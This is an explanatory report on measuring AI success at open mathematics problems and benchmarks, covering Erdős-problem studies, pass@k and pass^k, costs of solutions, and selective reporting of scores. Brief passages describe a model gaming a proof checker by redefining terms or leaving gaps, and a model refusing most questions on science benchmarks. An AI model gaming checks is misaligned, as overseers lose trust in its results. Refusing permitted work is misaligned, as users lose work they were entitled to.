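The database that Tao recommended is *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. It collects attempts at Erdős problems and at questions from MathOverflow, a forum for professional mathematicians. Most of the attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro. In January 2026 Tao put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With over 600 problems open, that meant roughly six to 12 solutions, which Tao considered impressive, though most were to easier problems.

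This rate is rough. Tao gave no count, and the database marks a problem as "solved" whenever a model's output claims to solve it, so counting those entries would measure how often models claim success. Separate review labels cover correctness and include "incorrect", "trivial", "plausible" and "accepted", as well as "unreviewed". Contributors also decide which attempts to submit, so some failures may be missing even from this database.

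Feng and colleagues avoided selecting problems by trying every Erdős problem then marked open. From 2 to 9 December 2025, their team at Google DeepMind and several universities ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini model, on all 700. Aletheia includes a checker that reads proofs in ordinary language and rejects those it finds faulty, and people graded the rest.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
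| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Seemingly new solutions among these | 5 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. In some of these cases, the website had left out a condition that was in Erdős's writings. More often, Aletheia had used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the website's definitions.

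Aletheia's 13 results amount to 1.9% of the 700 problems, which is higher than the rate at which it proves open conjectures. For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia found a solution already in print, and for three more it produced a proof that people later found in the literature. The other five solutions seem to be new, but three of them settle only one part of a question with several parts. The remaining two, or 0.3% of the pool, are complete, though one follows immediately from published results.

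If success means correctly proving the statement as Aletheia interpreted it, the same data give a higher rate of at least 63 in 700, or 9%. The true rate could be higher still, because people did not grade the answers that the checker had rejected. The pool also included an unknown number of questions that somebody had already answered or that the website had misstated, and these do not test whether a model can solve an open problem.

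Feng and colleagues emphasised these numbers on Tao's advice. They point out that people who argue that AI speeds up science usually present its successes and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers. In their own study, the slowest step was finding out whether a correct answer was new and addressed the intended problem. These checks cut the number of new solutions from nine to five. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones, so another of the five may since have been found in print. The team also waited for complete results before publishing anything, and meanwhile others independently solved several of the same problems.

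In May 2026 a different DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. The team used these 353 because volunteers and researchers had already written them in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of a problem. They came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

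Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, measured a far higher rate that August. The benchmark has 492 conjectures that contributors added to entries in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. With one attempt and up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%. On a random sample of 100 with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%.

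AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind had used earlier in the year, resolved 44 of the same 492 conjectures (9%) at a similar cost per solution. Because the pool is fixed, the rise from 44 to 147 cannot come from trying more problems, so it shows that systems improved. Part of the improvement may come from the simpler harness rather than the newer models, since Adamczewski changed both.

The 30% and Tao's 1 to 2% come from differently chosen sets of problems, so they don't show that AI became at least 15 times better at open problems between January and August. The conjectures in OEIS Open come from a list of 2,649, from which Gemini picked 500 with instructions to choose interesting ones that were not famous and were "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or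 references.

One conjecture in the set, which dates only from 2025, is that when each of the squares 1², 2², …, *n*² is divided by *n*, the remainders add up to at most (*n*² − 1)/2. A model proved this for $86. The proof uses some serious number theory, so the conjecture was not trivial, but it had been open for about a year and probably few people had tried it.

### Long open and little studied

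A model's score can depend heavily on which problems are chosen. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the OEIS sample at up to $200 per conjecture, but none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős at up to $300. Both tests required a Lean proof or disproof and allowed one attempt. But Bloom had chosen the 68 as the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

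Some of the gap may come from the work of writing proofs in Lean. According to Epoch AI, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it depended on a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find the right argument for a hard problem but run out of budget before finishing the formal proof.

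A problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty, because a problem can stay open for 50 years without anyone working on it. News stories still tend to describe difficulty this way, as in "a 50-year-old problem". Tao warned, according to The Decoder, that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. In the interview with Patel, he said that almost all of the roughly 50 problems AI had helped solve by then had essentially no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually and written nothing down.

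The experts in the Gemini study took a similar view of their own results. They judged that none of the five new solutions deserved a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The right specialist could easily have solved any of the five problems, but none had had both the time and a reason to look.

Neglected problems are also the first that an automated search reaches. Tao observed that the more of the work AI does alone, the simpler the solution tends to be, and attributed this partly to selection. A program can run through hundreds of obscure questions overnight, whereas people who work closely with a model tend to work on harder ones. The solutions that AI finds alone may therefore make it look weaker than it is on problems that people care about, although the age of the problems it solves this way makes it look stronger.

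A better measure of a problem's difficulty is how much work people have already put into it, as shown by papers and partial results. Erdős's prizes, which ranged from $10 to thousands of dollars, are another clue because they reflected his view of a problem's importance or difficulty.

### Famous problems that AI solved

AI has also solved problems that are hard by these better measures, including the unit distance conjecture and Erdős problems 146 and 183. According to Quanta Magazine, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

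Hobbyists have had such successes too. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Price got a solution from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. In this case the problem's age did reflect its difficulty, because leading mathematicians had tried it and failed.

Erdős problem 1 concerns sets of *n* whole numbers between 1 and *N* in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, … form such a set with *N* = 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős, who called this "perhaps my first serious problem", conjectured in 1931 that *N* could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture. That solution cost more than the benchmark's $300 limit, so it did not count towards Astra's official score of two out of 68. The other four models they tested solved none.

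When Bloom compiled the 68 in August 2026, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to the list on Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. Tao's remark in January that the median Erdős problem was out of reach described the models of that month and was soon outdated. The 17 solutions do not give a success rate for any one model, because the list includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts.

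## Repeated attempts and the budget behind a success

A laboratory's chance of having a success to publish depends on the model, how many attempts the laboratory makes, and how much it spends on each. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a laboratory that makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one solution.

### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the chance *p* that a single attempt at a task succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, which is *p*ᵏ. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

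A pass@k figure means very little without the value of *k*, because with enough attempts pass@k approaches 100% for any task the model can solve at all. A model needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and 299 if each has a 1% chance. Even a program that guesses among four options has a pass@10 of 94%.

The two measures can also distinguish models with the same average. For example, one model might always solve the same half of a benchmark's tasks, while another solves every task half the time.

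| | Always solves the same half | Solves each task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3% |

Someone looking for solutions to publish would prefer the model on the right, while someone who needs the same job done every day would prefer the one on the left, provided the job is in the half it can do.

The formulas apply to one task at a time, so a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks. Putting the overall 50% into the formula would give 97% for both models, which is far too high for the one on the left.

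Real models fail partly through bad luck and partly because some tasks are too hard for them. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's article on the OpenAI model of that name, reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. With a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved 96% within four. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. The three extra attempts recovered 93% of the tasks that Astra had failed at first, but only 29% of those that Sol had failed. Most of Astra's first failures were bad luck, while most of Sol's were on tasks it could seldom or never do.

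Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* provides an older example from which all three measures can be calculated. It describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved four of them both times. Its pass@1 was therefore 13%, its pass@2 was 17%, and its pass^2 was 8%. The runs used different set-ups (ChatGPT's web app and Epoch AI's own harness), which may explain some of the variation.

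Epoch AI also counts the problems that any model has solved in any run, a measure it jokingly calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink". Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that this count reached 17 of the 48 after GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run. The count roughly shows what the models of the time could solve between them, but it is a poor predictor of what later models will solve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on the same benchmark.

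### Estimating the measures from a set of attempts

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a number of recorded attempts. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave the standard method in 2021, in their paper on Codex, a model that wrote computer programs. If a model made *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. With one success in ten attempts and *k* = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 126 contain only failures, so the estimate is 50%.

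Putting the observed 10% into 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ would give 41%. This treats the five attempts as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can be counted twice, and the result is too low on average. Chen and colleagues' estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off unless the number of attempts, *n*, is much larger than *k*. If *k* equals *n*, for instance, the estimate can only be 0 or 100%.

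An estimate of the success rate also requires that the number of attempts not depend on the results. Suppose a laboratory tests a model with *p* = 0.1, stops at the first success, and divides one by the number of attempts. Its estimate will sometimes be 100% and sometimes 5%, and will average 26% instead of the true 10%, even though the laboratory reported every attempt.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent acts as a customer service representative. The corresponding estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. The metric suits customer service because a company gains little from an agent that handles a refund correctly in one conversation out of five.

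### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 conjectures, about a tenth of the Erdős problems open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for difficulty and interest and set no upper limit on difficulty.

Bloom also tried to make the problems independent, so that solving one would not immediately solve another, but this worked only in part. Seven problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single new insight could conceivably settle all seven. The question of how many colours the plane needs appears as three conjectures, one each for five, six and seven colours, so OpenAI's October proof that five are too few settles only one of them.

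A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Fifty of the statements come from Google DeepMind's public library of formal conjectures. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. The model works in an isolated container without internet access. It has a computer algebra system, an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers and a tool that displays its remaining time and tokens, and it can delegate work to copies of itself. Adamczewski and Bloom included delegation and the paper collection in case later models could use them better, although neither had made a difference to accuracy on the easier conjectures of OEIS Open.

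A separate program called Comparator checks the submission in another container. It confirms that the proof establishes exactly the required statement, that the definitions are unchanged, and that no step relies on an unapproved assumption. It then reruns the whole proof through Lean's core. A model therefore cannot score by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or by leaving a gap in the proof and marking it for later.

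Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when it has a verified proof or has used up $300 or 72 hours of working time. It can try and discard as many ideas as those limits allow. Pass@1 on this benchmark is therefore quite different from pass@1 on a test where the model gives one answer and stops.

Of the five models in the September results, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

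Problem 74 is whether a network can need infinitely many colours even though each finite part of it is almost two-colourable. Erdős and two co-authors suspected that it could, however strictly one defined "almost". Astra's proof shows that under a strict enough definition three colours always suffice. Problem 126 is about how many different primes must appear among the factors of the sums of pairs of numbers from a set.

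The zeros don't necessarily mean that a model made no real progress on a problem. Writing proofs in Lean takes extra work, and a model gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply another famous open problem, even though mathematicians often consider a question settled by such a result.

### The pricing correction

Astra's official score could easily have been three. OpenAI had not published the model's prices when the test was run, so the harness calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that had supposedly stopped at $300 had used $545 to $572.

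Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt at the real prices and counted only solutions that cost less than $300. This excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. The failures did not need revising, since an attempt that failed with more than $500 would hardly have succeeded with $300.

The correction has an acknowledged flaw. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left, and the model paced its work accordingly. If it had seen the true figure, it might have dropped a weak idea sooner or begun the Lean proof earlier. The correction still seems reasonable because the alternative was to discard the whole run, but the difference between two and three solutions depends partly on an accounting error.

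Contamination will be a problem for later models, because solutions to many of the 68 conjectures are now public. As of 29 October, every model that Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions existed. For models with later cutoffs, Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing the conjectures solved before the cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

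### What further attempts found

Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the harness. Across these attempts and the benchmark run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The table gives the results for every conjecture with more than one completed attempt.

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
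| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405, $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | | |

Epoch AI stresses that these results are not a benchmark score. The other four models had no extra attempts, so a fair comparison is still two against zero.

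Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table (7.3%), and these successes were concentrated in just five of the 61 conjectures. If every attempt had had a 7.3% chance of success, about three attempts per conjecture would have solved roughly 12 conjectures. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt but never solved most of the others, so its results are much closer to those of the imaginary model that always solves the same tasks.

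The 172 failures make it unlikely that the 56 unsolved conjectures were, on the whole, easy for Astra. If each attempt had had a 3% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures in a row would have been about 0.5%. But three failures are weak evidence about any single conjecture. One that Astra can solve in one attempt out of five would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time. Problems 548 and 571 would each have looked hopeless if Epoch AI had left out the one attempt that worked.

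Repeated solutions can also show whether a model has more than one approach to a problem. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. They expect a proper judgement to take time, because whether two proofs count as different is partly a matter of taste.

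### The cost of a success

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. The two official solutions cost $218 and $247. The expected cost is over 40 times as high as either figure because it includes the failed attempts.

The gap is wider when all the extra attempts are included. Epoch AI's total cost was more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. The 14 successful attempts together cost $4,566, about 2% of the total. A laboratory that reported only the cheapest solution to each of the five conjectures could truthfully say it had solved five hard Erdős problems for less than $1,600.

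The returns also diminished quickly. The benchmark run yielded two official solutions and cost roughly $20,000, according to Epoch AI. The other $200,000 or so yielded three more, including the disproof of problem 1, which the benchmark run had already produced. The $20,000 seems to count each failed attempt at its nominal limit. At $545 to $572 per failure, the computing actually used in that run would have cost about $37,000.

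The spending limit on each attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. Judging by the costs in the table, with a limit of $100 Astra would have solved problem 74 in two of six attempts and problem 126 in none of four. With $200 it would have solved them in four of six and two of four, and with $300 it would have solved both every time. These figures are rough because a model given a smaller budget may work differently.

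OpenAI's October release solved many of the 68 conjectures, apparently without enormous spending on each. Leech and colleagues convert the reported average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro into very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result. They conclude that OpenAI cannot have used swarms of 10,000 agents, as it had before. A better model probably explains part of this. Another part of the explanation is that Astra had to write its proofs in Lean to score at all, while many of the October papers have no complete Lean proof. The October average also leaves out the failures, so it can't be compared with the $10,000.

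On somewhat easier problems, a success can be far cheaper. First Proof (2026) tested AI systems in October on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven for $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. The two additional correct answers cost over $900 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on the problem, but quoting only the nine solutions or only the $36 would be misleading.

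### When pass@k is the right measure

Pass@k is a fair measure when a reliable checker that costs little to run can pick out the correct attempts. FrontierMath Erdős has such a checker, Comparator. If a model fails 19 times and then produces a proof that Comparator accepts, the mathematician has a proof, and the failures cost only money. Pass@k is also fair for programs with thorough tests and for searches for mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to verify.

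Without a checker, the user has to choose among the answers. With *p* = 0.1 and 20 attempts, about two answers will be correct and 18 wrong. A user who cannot tell them apart and picks at random has a 10% chance of being right, the same as with one attempt, even though pass@20 is 88%. Taking the most common answer can help if answers are short and the model's mistakes vary. It does not help if the model usually makes the same mistake, or if the answers are long proofs that are all worded differently.

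An imperfect checker becomes less trustworthy as correct answers get rarer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, only about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if it is right 1% of the time, about half of them are. More attempts do not improve this proportion, because they add accepted wrong answers along with the correct ones. This happened with Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems, where most of the answers its checker accepted were fundamentally flawed.

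Comparator's defences against cheating matter because a model making hundreds of long attempts has many opportunities to find a weakness in the checker by accident, and pass@k would count one such accident as a success.

### Consistency from run to run

A hospital or airline usually cannot run an AI agent 20 times and keep the best result, because many actions are hard to undo. It needs the agent to work every time, so the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all k attempts. An agent with a 99% chance of completing a task has only a 37% chance of completing it 100 times in a row.

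In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured reliability separately from accuracy. They borrowed the approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers want to know how a system behaves when it fails as well as how often it fails. One of their twelve metrics, outcome consistency, measures whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way. To calculate it, they ran each task several times, found the share of successes *p̂*, and averaged (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks.

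The result is 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds in exactly half of its runs. In the earlier example, the model that always solves the same half of the tasks would get 1. The model that solves each task half the time should get 0, but with only five runs per task it would get 0.2 on average, because some tasks would look consistent by chance. A model that fails every task also gets 1, so the metric is informative only alongside a success rate.

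Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose considerably. All the leading companies' models had similar scores. The researchers singled out consistency and predictability as the areas most in need of work. Predictability is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. It matters for repeated attempts too, because confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones would partly make up for the lack of a checker.

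Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports the same overall finding, and the team's page on GPT-5.5, *Agent*, gives more detail. The model had 62.8% accuracy and 0.61 consistency on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. Its robustness to rephrased instructions and faulty tools was at least 0.95 on both. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, so it may be rising slowly partly because robustness is already close to the maximum.

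Two thirds of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, rather than on outcomes. That is useful for a bank that has to audit its agent's actions, but it suits mathematics badly. Astra would lose points for proving problem 126 in three different ways, which a mathematician would count in its favour. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied methods can be welcome in open-ended work, and suggest leaving out the part of the score that penalises them in such cases.

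Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy. If a model's average success rate is 98%, its outcome consistency must be at least 0.92, because there are too few failures to make many tasks unpredictable. At an average of 50%, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Repeated runs are therefore most informative on tasks that are hard but not impossible for a model. For Astra, these include problems 1, 548 and 571, where a single run could have made it look either brilliant or incapable.

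## Choosing which benchmark, setting and model version to report

A benchmark average counts a model's failures as well as its successes, so it avoids the main problem with showcase examples. But a results table contains only the averages that someone chose to publish, and most of them would change with a different prompt, effort level or model version. If a developer makes these choices after seeing the scores, the published average is a selected example too.

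### The choices behind a results table

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. As Chan points out, OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, while the rivals' scores in the same comparison came from direct answers. When it answered directly, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The announcement also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used when it launched Claude 3 Opus earlier that year.

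Anthropic compared Opus with GPT-4's scores from March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan did not think Anthropic's comparison was unreasonable, and still considered Opus slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time.

A developer can also sample many answers to each question and score only the most common one. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and its answers are independent, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 63 about 95% of the time. Such a score is not comparable with a rival's score based on one answer per question.

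The effort level, which controls how long a model reasons, can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. With the same harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose a developer tests *m* equally good versions of a model and publishes the best score, and each score differs from the true value by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. A single score has probability Φ(*x*) of being less than *x*σ above the true value. The best score is below that level only if all *m* scores are, which has probability Φ(*x*)ᵐ. For ten versions, this probability reaches 50% at about *x* = 1.5, because Φ(1.5) is about 0.933 and 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. The best of ten scores therefore typically exceeds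 the true value by about 1.5σ. For 27 versions, the average excess is about 2.0σ.

If a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question test, σ is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. The best of ten versions will look nearly eight points better than it is. With 10,000 questions, σ is half a point and the overestimate is less than one point.

In practice the effect is smaller, because all the versions answer the same questions. Much of the five-point error comes from which 100 questions happen to be in the test, and a set that suits one version of a model usually suits the others. This part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together, so picking the best version does not select for it. If the correlation between any two versions' errors is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to just under four points. Choosing among benchmarks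 is different, because each has its own questions and a developer can pick the benchmarks that happened to suit the model.

Versions also differ in quality, which makes choosing the best one sensible. If the true differences are as large as the errors in the scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. Testing the winner again on new questions shows how much of that lead remains.

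### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. Companies could test variants there privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that between January and March 2025, Google tested ten such variants and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for vision models. These counts are estimates, since the researchers identified anonymous models by asking the models who had made them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

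To measure the effect, they entered one Cohere model twice without telling the operators. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between its two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals for the identical entries overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, but a company that can publish only the better of two entries benefits from the noise.

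The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave inconsistent figures: about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The best-of-*m* formula supports LMArena here. For evenly matched models, 3,000 votes give a σ of roughly six points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The intervals in Cohere's experiment were wider, at about ±21 points. If they were 95% intervals, σ was about 11, and the best of 27 would score a little over 20 points too high. That is far below 100, but a 17-point gap spanned four places in the ranking.

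A separate problem was that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly downloadable version to the Arena.

The platform, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. New votes should remove most of the inflation that Singh and colleagues described, because they play no part in choosing the winning model.

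Companies may still test several variants, however, and Arena shares those results only with them, so outsiders still cannot tell how many variants a company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

### Random seeds and settings

Even a single version of a model can get many different scores. Reasoning models choose their words partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the seed. One of the tests was AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

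The reported standard deviation across seeds is 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the full range of scores rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 problems can hardly exceed nine points if the answers are independent. No standard deviation in the main results is above nine points.

Settings mattered about as much. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on a different computing cluster moved them by up to eight points. Switching evaluation software left one model's score unchanged but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%, though some of that difference may be chance because each model was run with only three seeds.

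Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. One small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The developers of Open-RS, a set of three models trained from it, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on this and similar tests. In the retest, the three averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Of the models trained from the same DeepSeek model, only DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0%, showed robust gains across benchmarks. The best of ten runs of the original model would be expected to score about 36%, close to DeepScaleR's average.

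By contrast, models that developers had trained on worked solutions from larger models consistently beat the models they started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and reporting the mean and standard deviation. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), a developer's report from that April, similarly calls accuracy comparisons on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 questionable and notes that even two sets of five runs can differ.

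These findings describe small models in 2025 that often solved about a third of a very short test. Scores are less noisy when accuracy is close to 100%. On 100 questions, σ falls from five points at 50% accuracy to 1.4 points at 98%, and Astra scores roughly 98% on some benchmarks. Newer tests can also be more stable. *DERELAB* (2026) tested eight models on 20 random draws of reasoning questions and found that about 95% of the variation in scores persisted from draw to draw. However, the questions were easy, and this percentage is high whenever the models' scores differ widely, even if each score moves by a few points between draws.

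Randomness in training is still a problem in 2026. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining a model with a new seed changed its accuracy more than any tested change to the data or training method. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), standard deviations across three training seeds were mostly between one and three points, but reached almost seven in one case. If a developer trains a model several times and reports the best run, readers may credit a new method with a gain that was partly luck.

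### GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's table and elsewhere

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Its results table has 40 rows. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's leading model at the time, has no score in 23 of them, and Astra is ahead in 15 of the other 17. Some of the gaps have a legitimate reason, such as those in three of the science benchmarks, where OpenAI left Fable 5.1 out because the model refuses most of the questions.

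Each score in OpenAI's table is "the maximum at any effort". On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI also gave Astra extra instructions to write clean code and follow each project's conventions, though it says it did not optimise them for the test. Even so, Astra leads only three of the six coding rows. Claude models lead the other three by 1.1 points or less, which suggests that Astra was roughly level with the best models.

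Independent testers reached similar or less favourable conclusions. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, uses Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra led overall with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found the two level on its coding index.

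| Measure | Source | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | OpenAI | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% |
| DeepSWE (coding) | Artificial Analysis | 68% | 72% | Not given |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | 62 | 55 | 62 |
| Software engineering index | Lee | 164 | Not given | 167 |

Astra scored higher than its predecessor, Sol, on DeepSWE when OpenAI ran the test, but lower when Artificial Analysis ran it. The differences are small enough that the settings or chance could explain the reversal.

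The harness made a far larger difference on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's table gives Astra 99.9% and Sol 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. Sol used the standard one, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, while Astra used one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's, so the table overstated a real improvement.

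OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) makes a reasonable case for the company's harness, arguing that discarding a model's reasoning after every move understates what the model can do in OpenAI's products. Enabling the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. But OpenAI therefore knew how much the harness mattered when it printed Sol's 7.8% beside Astra's 99.9%. ARC Prize now reports clearly labeled results from both harnesses, so readers can compare models under the same conditions.

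Developers can also leave a benchmark out of a results table. OpenAI created GDPval, which tests economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, but its Astra announcement gave no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis ran its own adaptation of GDPval and rated Astra about 45 points below Sol. We don't know whether OpenAI left the benchmark out because it saw a similar drop or for another reason.

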